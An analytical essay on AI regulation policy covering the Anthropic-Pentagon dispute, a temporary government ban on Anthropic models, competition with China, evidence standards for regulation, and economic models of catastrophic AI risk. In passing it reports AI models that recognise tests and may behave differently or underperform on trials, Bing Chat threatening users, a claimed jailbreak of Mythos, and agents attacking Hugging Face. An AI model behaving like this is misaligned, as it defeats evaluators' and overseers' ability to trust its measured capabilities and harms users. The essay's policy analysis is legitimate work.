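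Ball is generally sceptical of regulation but makes an exception for catastrophic misuse of AI, partly because he fears the state. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), he predicts that once national-security officials understand what frontier AI can do, they will try to keep it for themselves and anyone they consider worthy. He thinks libertarians who deny that the risks exist are only delaying this a little. He would rather define the state's role narrowly now and put private institutions between the government and the developers.

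Anthropic's dispute with the US government is the obvious test of this fear. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The label bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. The courts have disagreed about the government's motive. In August Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel label imposed under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent it from performing military tasks (Huamani (2026),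 in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge replied that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law was written for.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. Any army has good reasons to avoid a supplier that might refuse an order, and it can do so by buying from someone else. The label goes further because it also affects what other companies may use.

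The second episode was the ban in June. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners, in the United States or abroad, from using it or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or got around its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government gave only verbal evidence, and the technique it described found minor flaws that other companies' models could also find. The public knows this evidence mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling it weak.

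The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again after about two weeks, and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to future frontier models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to go public at the time, and that the risk of another ban would have cast doubt on the offering. A government can get many concessions from a company in that position without passing a law.

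Officials may have imposed the ban out of fear rather than spite, and they would have been blamed for a serious attack but not for 18 days of lost work. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) compares the episode to a country with no drug regulator panicking over a few side effects and banning a promising drug indefinitely. He complains that there was no text to analyse and no policy to criticise. That secrecy is a large part of the problem, because outsiders can't tell a reasonable precaution from a punishment.

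Opponents of AI regulation can fairly cite this dispute as a warning. But the government used existing procurement and export laws, so the lack of an AI statute did not protect Anthropic. A good statute might have protected it by requiring written evidence, applying the same test to every developer and allowing a quick appeal. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process of that kind. However, a statute that didn't also limit officials' existing powers would give them another power without restraining them.

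Ball's private institutions would have the same problem, because officials could bypass them. Developers might also choose and pay their own examiners. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings were far too high.

### Competition with China

Another common objection is that American rules would help China. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The leading country can find software flaws before its rivals do, and its companies win customers around the world. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead and those advantages, and its strict rules would then apply to models that are no longer the best.

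How much a rule would reduce America's AI lead over China depends on what it delays. If every American model has to wait a month for testing, the lead in released models shrinks from seven months to six. The loss doesn't grow with each new model, because developers can work on the next one while they wait. But a year-long American pause in training would turn a seven-month lead into a five-month deficit if Chinese developers carried on as before. A requirement to publish safety practices would have almost no effect on the lead, and a requirement to protect models from theft could help preserve it.

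Chinese competition also reduces the benefit of American rules. If Chinese companies give away a model with the same dangerous abilities seven months later, withholding an American model delays public access to those abilities by only seven months. That may be enough time to fix a lot of software, but not to build a national system of vaccine factories.

Export controls on chips can make up for time spent on safety testing because they slow Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. If the controls add three months to the American lead, American developers can use one month for testing and still be further ahead than before. But the controls also hurt American chipmakers and encourage China to make its own chips. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after the government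 restricted one of its chips for the Chinese market. The controls also require a lot of officials, who have to judge which chips matter and catch smugglers. Anyone who trusts the government to do this can't consistently argue that it knows too little to understand a safety report.

Controls on access to finished models are harder to defend on these grounds. The June ban cut off allies along with rivals and gave foreign businesses a reason to prefer a Chinese model they could download and keep. *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argued that the ban wouldn't help because the danger comes from the general rise in AI capabilities, not any one model.

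### Why the type of rule matters so much

Most of these harms grow as rules get stricter. A badly chosen research grant wastes money and a badly written disclosure rule creates useless paperwork, but neither can stop a good model from reaching patients. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that some measures reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation, and that governments should build expertise before they regulate heavily. Building expertise would also reduce the knowledge problem.

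Requiring a licence to train a model raises nearly all the problems. Officials would probably ask established developers for advice, and a hostile administration could stop a company before it had anything to show the public. Letting officials test models and block them is less risky because there is at least a model to examine. It still requires trust in the examiners, so it needs a stronger justification than a disclosure rule.

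The harm a policy does can depend on how predictable it is as well as how strict it is. Even a voluntary programme can leave a company guessing about what officials will do if it declines. The White House imposed the June ban less than two weeks after promising voluntary testing. Stout worries about handing policymakers "a very large hammer labeled 'AI'", and a vague power to act against anything unsafe would fit that description better than a strict but specific rule.

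Doing nothing also has a political risk, because governments often write their worst laws in an emergency. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, with one vote against it in the Senate. The government later used the Act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 a federal oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. An appeals court ruled the next year that the Act had never authorised the programme.

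If Congress passed a careful AI law now, it might have to improvise less after a major attack. That might not be enough, since the United States already had a surveillance law in 2001 and Congress weakened its limits after the September 11 attacks. But an agency that had been testing models for years could at least tell a frightened Congress which ones were dangerous. In June 2026, however, nobody outside the government could check whether the agency knew which ones were dangerous.

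## Should governments wait for stronger evidence?

An agency that has tested AI models for years will cope better in a crisis than one that has just started, but a government has to set it up before anyone can prove the danger is real. The British academic David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1910, for example, a city could have planned its streets to keep cars away from homes, but few people foresaw how much traffic there would be.

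The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which deliberately recommends no policies.

Evidence on AI also goes out of date quickly. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, whereas a major law usually takes years. Tests before release have become less reliable, because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently. Dependence on AI is also growing, as Collingridge would have predicted. Hospitals, banks and schools rely on the same few models, so fixing a fault after release can disrupt all of them.

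### The case for waiting

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wants governments to keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, accepts that some new dangers need new policies, as internet worms did when programs began spreading by themselves from one computer to another. But he thinks people who worry about AI have a poor record. They feared that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was too dangerous to release, yet far stronger models did little harm in the years that followed. They also expected deepfakes to skew the 2024 US election. a16z still applies his test to new AI laws in *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*. Casado has money at stake, and he told Fortune (2024) that as a venture capitalist he has a bias and should not drive the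 conversation.

Casado's two examples were indeed false alarms, but GPT-2's harmlessness is very weak evidence about a model that can take over a simulated company network. By late 2026, AI has made cyberattacks faster and cheaper, so his own test gives a different answer for them. Someone who agreed with Casado in 2024 now has a reason to consider new measures against cyberattacks, though not necessarily rules on AI models.

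Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, set a less demanding test. They want "highly committal" policies to meet "a high evidentiary standard", but don't define either term. Requiring a licence to train models would presumably count as highly committal, while requiring companies to report incidents probably wouldn't, because the paper recommends more transparency, monitoring after release and an early warning system. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* reports that many of the same researchers later asked governments to help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

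Ball argues for waiting mainly because we don't know what the technology will look like. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of "continual learning", the ability to pick up new skills on the job. Developers might achieve it by giving a model an enormous short-term memory, and then the rules might not need to change much. Or the model might keep updating its own weights, so that the version officials tested last month would no longer be the one in use. A rule written for one design could suit the other very badly. Ball also fears that interest groups would take over an agency set up to prevent catastrophes. Teachers' unions, for example, might press it to protect their members' jobs.

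His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that the situation will always be changing, so a government that waits for clarity may miss its chance. Wiblin would rather start early and improve the rules each year, as a technology company improves a product. This works only if legislators actually revise the rules, and he acknowledged that they often don't.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. Total development cost more, but the threshold would still have looked obsolete within months, and changing it would have required another bill.

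Amodei describes a similar problem with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He writes that when the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, unimportant ones can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. Anthropic can rewrite its policy much more easily than Congress can rewrite a statute.

### Who will collect the evidence?

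The argument for waiting assumes that better evidence will arrive. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, doubt that it will arrive by itself, because companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat became hostile and threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have a legal reason not to investigate too closely. Lawyers commonly advise them against putting safety concerns in writing, since a plaintiff could use the records in court.

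Some harms are also harder to measure, and a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and partly because of that record, engineers neglected warnings about the tenth. The launch would have met a standard that counts only observed harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore also counts modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence.

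Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by making them document risks. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation and a required nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence.

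They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the US federal government had fully adopted only one, a public institute that studies AI risks.

Critics might object that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is the purpose of evidence. That seems right, although it doesn't address Ball's worry about an agency that drifts from its purpose. Casper and colleagues also call the cost of registration practically negligible. That is plausible for a handful of frontier developers, but the cost of an independent assessment might not be negligible for a start-up.

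Casper and colleagues disagree with Bommasani and colleagues on policy less than their paper's title suggests. Both groups want more transparency and would demand more evidence for stricter rules. The main difference is that Casper and colleagues want disclosure laws now, whereas Bommasani and colleagues said in 2024 that transparency requirements would help but that their scope needed more study.

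### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues also suspect the motives of some people who ask for more evidence. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign of denial and later regretted it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

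They found that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* didn't list the business ties of five of the 17 people who wrote it. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note added in October 2024 said that several had unlisted affiliations but didn't name the affiliations.

Readers should have been told about those ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. The similar wording proves little, because honest and dishonest calls for caution sound much the same. The evidence against tobacco was also much stronger. By 1965, large studies had been linking smoking to lung cancer for 15 years, and the US Surgeon General had declared it a cause. Nobody had comparable evidence in 2024 that AI would cause mass casualties. Some AI executives also talk often about the danger of their products, which tobacco executives denied.

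The comparison works better when it comes to who has the data. Tobacco and oil companies knew from their own research about harms that they played down in public. AI developers likewise have test results and records of misuse that nobody else can see. This is a good reason to make them disclose that information, but it isn't evidence of what the disclosures would reveal.

### What waiting is worth

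Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Opponents of early regulation often argue that waiting has option value because a government can still regulate later. Restricting an activity to prevent harm also has option value, because the government can still allow the activity later. Which choice has more depends on whether regulating unnecessarily or waiting too long would be harder to undo.

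Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a new AI capability is dangerous. If it is, it does $50 billion of harm a year. A rule would prevent all of that harm and cost $20 billion a year. The example covers two years. The government can act now or wait a year, when everyone will find out whether the danger is real.

If the government acts now and can repeal the rule, it pays $20 billion in the first year and keeps the rule only if the danger is real. The expected cost is 20 + 0.3 × 20 = $26 billion. If it waits, it takes a 30% chance of $50 billion in harm during that year and then adopts the rule only if the danger is real. The expected cost is then 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = $21 billion, so waiting is better.

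Now suppose that the harm, once it starts, continues through the second year whatever the government does. Waiting then costs 0.3 × (50 + 50) = $30 billion, so acting is better. But if legislators can't repeal the rule, acting costs $40 billion for certain, and waiting is better again:

| | A rule can stop the harm later | Nothing can stop the harm once it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators can repeal the rule | Act: $26 billion. **Wait: $21 billion** | **Act: $26 billion.** Wait: $30 billion |
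| Legislators can't repeal the rule | Act: $40 billion. **Wait: $21 billion** | Act: $40 billion. **Wait: $30 billion** |

The bottom right result depends on the size of the harm. If the harm exceeds about $67 billion a year, the government should act even if it can never repeal the rule. A severe pandemic would cost many times that.

The example also shows how much information is worth. If nobody learned anything in the first year, the government's best choice in the top left case would be never to adopt the rule, at an expected cost of $30 billion. Learning the truth reduces that cost to $21 billion, so a reporting requirement that supplied the answer would be worth up to $9 billion. This illustrates Casper and colleagues' argument that waiting has option value only if somebody is learning in the meantime.

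Real cases are rarely as clear as the table. Ordinary break-ins belong mostly in the left column, because a company can patch its software and recover. An engineered virus and a dangerous model that people have already downloaded belong in the right column. Governments can partly choose the row, since an expiry date makes a rule much easier to end.

Deregulation can be hard to reverse too. The Senate rejected a 2025 proposal to block most state AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock objected to the proposal because Congress enacts so few bills, only 27 in 2023. If the block had turned out to be a mistake, Congress would have struggled to undo it and probably wouldn't have replaced it with a federal law soon.

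### Preparing before regulating

Winter and Bullock propose that governments build expertise before regulating heavily, a plan they call "radical optionality". Governments would protect whistleblowers, pay for model evaluations, hire technical experts and require companies to report safety information. These measures can cost companies very little. By Winter and Bullock's account, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months.

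They want to start early because a government needs time to build expertise. It has to recruit people who could earn far more at an AI company, and set up secure ways to handle secrets. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, similarly argue that future AI risks will be harder to handle ad hoc. Mythos Preview was a fairly easy case, because one company had the model and chose to hold it back. Winter and Bullock observe that releasing it without warning would probably have been legal, so an employee who reported such a plan might not have had whistleblower protection.

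Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on this. They reason that even a 5 percent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify the cost. But the same reasoning would justify almost any programme with AI in its name, including ones that compete for the same few experts. Their argument is more persuasive as a case for modest increases. The UK's AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even the UK's funding is too little.

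Preparing better also makes a government more powerful. Winter and Bullock accept that officials might misuse new powers, so they leave emergency powers off their list and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. That reliance looks optimistic after the June ban on Anthropic's models, because the administration that imposed the ban would do much of the supervising. But the government evidently already had the power to switch a model off, and reporting rules and technical staff add little to it.

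The other kind of preparation is resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They don't think anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They would build resilience through stronger defences, more people able to respond and less dependence on any single safeguard. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because one failure could then affect everyone.

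Resilience measures such as secure software and disease surveillance are good choices for people who can't agree on a forecast, because they are useful whether AI advances quickly, slowly or not at all. But slow adoption is a problem among defenders. Attackers spread new hacking tools within weeks in autumn 2026, while many hospitals still struggle to install updates promptly. Resilience also helps least against very large, very fast harms, because there may be no time to recover.

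### What changed Ball's and Amodei's minds?

Ball opposed SB 1047 but later supported SB 53, partly because OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, convinced him that AI was close to superhuman ability in mathematics and coding. He also predicted that AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, and it was proved with AI in November 2026.

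So he read the evidence on capabilities well. But o1-preview mainly showed that there was less time to prepare than he had thought, not that anyone could use AI to cause a catastrophe. SB 1047 had also changed since the time he considered its liability provisions premature, and he and the bill's supporters had come to understand one another better. It is hard to say how much the evidence alone changed his mind.

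Ball adds that waiting did little harm, because no catastrophe happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 5 percent, we would expect 19 years out of 20 to pass without one. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he has also said that frightening cyber capabilities arrived roughly when expected. If people could see them coming, governments had time to prepare, which is a reason to build defences before the harm occurs.

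Amodei has moved further. In his June 2026 essay, he defends Anthropic's earlier support for transparency rules, which he hoped would reveal the risks clearly enough for legislators to target them, but he writes that now "the risks are clearly here". He wants qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed, but only because of those dangers and with protections against political favouritism. He would still wait for clearer evidence before adopting stricter measures. He thinks AI may one day need controls like those on nuclear material, but that governments shouldn't get ahead of themselves.

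Mythos Preview, the model that persuaded Amodei, is strong evidence about hacking but only indirect evidence about the other dangers. He only forecasts that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy may not be far behind. Stout warns that when people treat AI as a single thing, any one risk can seem to justify sweeping oversight. Evidence about hacking isn't enough by itself to justify letting officials block a model over biological risks.

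For biology, the lack of stronger evidence is a better reason to test AI models than to wait, because one forecast about dangerous capabilities has already come true and testing would show whether the next one has. Amodei proposes both a duty to test models and a power to block them. Congress could require testing for all four dangers now, but allow blocking for each danger only once the evidence reached a level set in advance. Winter and Bullock suggest conditional rules of this sort, and Bommasani and colleagues want a blueprint that matches possible discoveries to responses. For biology, the required evidence might be a laboratory trial in which novices with AI succeeded five times as often as those without it.

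Such a trigger would let people who disagree about the future agree on a law today, but it could also fail. A trial takes months, and a model that detects a test might perform below its ability. Congress would therefore need more than one trigger, such as a confirmed case of serious misuse or a warning from several independent laboratories. It would also have to choose who decides when a trigger has been met, preferably not the companies or the officials who would gain the power.

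## How do economists weigh a small chance of catastrophe against growth?

Deciding how dangerous a model must be before officials may block it means deciding how much risk to accept for the model's benefits. Economists usually compare risks and benefits by putting both in dollars. For deaths, US agencies use the "value of a statistical life", which the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts at around $10 million in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). It measures how people trade money against small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

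### A sum for engineered epidemics

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, certain AI capabilities raised the median expert's estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, that increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 extra deaths in an average year (0.012 × 100,000), which the government would value at $12 billion.

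The experts expected two safeguards, well-guarded proprietary models and compulsory DNA screening, to remove 1.1 of the 1.2 points. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 billion a year, an invented figure meant to cover screening, testing and some delayed research. The table compares the benefit under the survey's figures with the benefit if the added risk is a tenth as large. The last row counts only American deaths, assumed to be a fifth of the total, roughly their share of official Covid-19 deaths.

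| | Survey's figures | Ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the yearly chance of an epidemic | 1.1 points | 0.11 points |
| Deaths prevented in an average year | 1,100 | 110 |
| Benefit, counting everyone | $11 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Benefit, counting Americans only | $2.2 billion | $0.22 billion |

The safeguards are easily worth $1 billion under the survey's figures, but at the lower risk they barely pay for themselves, and a government that counted only its own citizens would reject them. The lower figure is plausible given the results of the Active Site laboratory trial.

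But 100,000 deaths is the smallest death toll the survey counted, and Covid-19 officially killed more than seven million people. If a typical engineered epidemic killed a million, every benefit in the table would be ten times larger, which would cancel out the lower probability. The cost is uncertain too, because keeping the best models proprietary would deprive people of powerful models they could download and adapt, and that loss might be far more than $1 billion. DNA screening alone would cost much less, so a government should judge the two safeguards separately.

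### Growth against extinction

This kind of calculation works for a disaster that leaves most people alive and the economy largely unchanged. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) examines a harder case, in which AI could make everyone much richer or kill everyone.

In his simpler model, consumption grows by 10 percent for each year that society uses advanced AI, but each year also brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society has to choose when to stop. Another year is worthwhile as long as

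δ × v < g

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. The first year of AI therefore costs 1 percent × 6 = 6 percent of consumption and brings a gain of 10 percent, so society should go ahead.

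As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. Society should stop when v reaches 10, since the loss from another year would then equal the gain. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount, while if γ is 2, each doubling brings half the improvement of the one before.

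| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, it should stop before consumption doubles. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, so society shouldn't use the AI at all under either value of γ. Jones calls both percentages "completely made up", but the recommendation depends heavily on them.

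When γ is above 1, there is also a limit to how good money can make life. If γ is 2, then on a scale where death is 0 and the life of an average American today is 6, a life with unlimited consumption is only 7. Risking death for unlimited consumption would mean risking 6 to gain 1, which nobody would do unless the odds were very good.

In Jones's second model, society faces the risk of extinction only once, at the start, and AI can also reduce death rates. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that society should accept under this model.

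| γ | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than unlimited wealth does. In the model, halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. The economic case for taking a large risk on AI therefore depends mostly on medicine. It would be much weaker if less dangerous AI could produce most of the same cures.

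Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones discounted the future less, the acceptable risk for unlimited consumption (with γ at 2) fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy more that people value. When the death rate was also halved, the same change raised the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because many future generations would also live longer. The 91 percent figure is this high partly because the population grows faster forever when fewer people die. In a simpler example without that growth, Jones found that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

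These models leave out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. They also treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many would disagree, because only extinction rules out any recovery.

The right γ for a whole society is debatable too. Most studies of individuals put it above 1, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026). Jones's model implies that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because they have more to gain from growth. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few politicians and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks. That is a reason to give the public some say, even if nobody can calculate the right amount of risk.

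### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and calculates how much society should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. If the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income every year, provided the spending reduces the risk.

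In the main example, Jones assumes that spending to reduce the risk is only moderately effective. The chance of extinction over the next decade is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output each year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in almost all the others. Jones placed no value on future generations in any of these runs.

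As with epidemics, a tenfold change in the risk reverses the conclusion. If the initial risk in the main example is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the best level of spending is zero. How much the spending would reduce the risk is also a guess. One percent of US output is about $300 billion a year, and nobody knows how to spend that much on AI safety without wasting most of it. But the first few billion would probably do much more good than the last, so the model is better evidence for increasing today's spending than for any particular target.

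Nearly all the benefit of safety research would go to people outside the AI companies, so Jones suggests studying a tax on AI chips to fund it. His argument supports public funding more directly than it supports restrictions on AI models.

### Should society learn by waiting or by using AI?

Jones's models treat the danger as known, but governments will learn more about it over time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy that adopts a new technology sector by sector while learning whether it is harmful. They found that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up as people learn more.

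Waiting has option value because some damage is irreversible. Suppose a sector would gain $10 billion this year by adopting AI now, but there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is harmful. If it is, the sector can't remove it, and society loses $5 billion next year and every year after that. Everyone will know by next year whether the AI is harmful, so waiting costs only this year's $10 billion.

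At a discount rate of 10 percent, losing $5 billion every year equals losing 5 / 0.10 = $50 billion today. A 10 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $5 billion, so the sector should adopt now. But suppose the AI keeps getting more powerful, and the yearly loss grows by 8 percent a year. The loss in today's terms is then 5 / (0.10 − 0.08) = $250 billion, the expected loss is $25 billion, and the sector should wait. If the AI is safe, the sector will get the later gains whether or not it waits. So faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly when the damage is large and grows with the technology's power.

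Private companies would still adopt too early. If they bear only a fifth of the loss, they compare a gain of $10 billion with an expected loss of $5 billion and go ahead. Acemoglu and Lensman found that applying the same rule to every sector helps but usually isn't enough, because sectors differ in how much damage they could do. A tax high enough to slow adoption by a power grid operator would be too high for a video game studio.

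This argument depends on people learning about the danger while they wait. Joshua Gans (2024) studied the case where they learn by using AI. In the example, waiting would then cost $10 billion a year and nobody would learn anything. Letting 2 percent of the sector try the AI would be better. The trial would bring in $0.2 billion and have an expected loss of $0.5 billion, a net cost of $0.3 billion for finding out whether the rest of the sector should follow. Gans concludes that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it.

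Both arguments can be right about different harms. Gans's argument fits when a chatbot gives voters the wrong deadline, because someone can notice the mistake and the company can correct it. It fits badly for a model that could help someone make a virus, because a single user in a small trial could do irreversible damage. Researchers can learn about that danger without a public release by running laboratory trials with harmless viruses.

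### Rules for a regulator who knows little

The developer usually learns about a danger before the government does, and the government may not know what the developer has found. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case, whatever the developer learns. Under the rule they found, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part and no further tax as development continues, but may not develop the technology past a hard limit.

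Suppose the next stage of development would bring $10 billion if it is safe and do $50 billion of harm if it isn't, but the developer would pay for only $10 billion of that harm. The developer will continue if it thinks the chance of harm is below 50 percent, but society would want it to continue only below about 17 percent. If the developer starts at 45 percent and lowers its estimate to 40 percent after a year without an accident, it will continue, although anyone who counted all the harm would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if a government relies on a tax that rises steadily with development, such weak optimism can lead to unlimited losses in the worst case, which a hard limit prevents.

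Below the limit, the government can leave the developer alone. If the developer finds something bad enough to make it stop, society would want it to stop too, because the developer is always more willing than society to continue.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the idea to cover learning both from use and from the passage of time. The best rule is then a speed limit, which caps how far the technology may advance by each date and changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose itself, and developers may go slower but not faster. Of the rules that do equally well in the worst case, this is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

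The model doesn't specify what the limit should be or how to enforce it. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, since more powerful models had not caused significant harm. They added that AI might still be some way from needing any policy action. The following month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The model also assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society. An official who wanted to punish a company could quite easily abuse an adjustable speed limit.

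### What could a slowdown guarantee?

Li Gan's model of the race between developers explained why none of them will slow down alone. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a rule could achieve if all developers obeyed it. The government promises that the monthly risk of losing control of AI will stay below a cap and that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late. The second promise is meant to stop a rival country from taking the lead.

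Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan again assumes that the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The calculation goes like this:

1. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows.
2. Bringing it under the cap means halving the danger 5.8 times.
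3. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole job takes about 17 months.
4. The government has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay.

Both promises are therefore impossible to keep if safety research is less than about 57 percent (17 / 30) as productive as Gan assumes. The real minimum is higher, because developers also need computing power to build the models. Gan proposes spending a year on safety research alone, then developing at the normal pace. Computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

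At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything in the first 30 months. If the government knows that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, it can reach the same 8 percent risk with a milder plan, under which customers lose only 4.1 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore greatly reduce customers' losses from a slowdown. If the research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and one rule Gan tested, a limit on the computing power for building better models, would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

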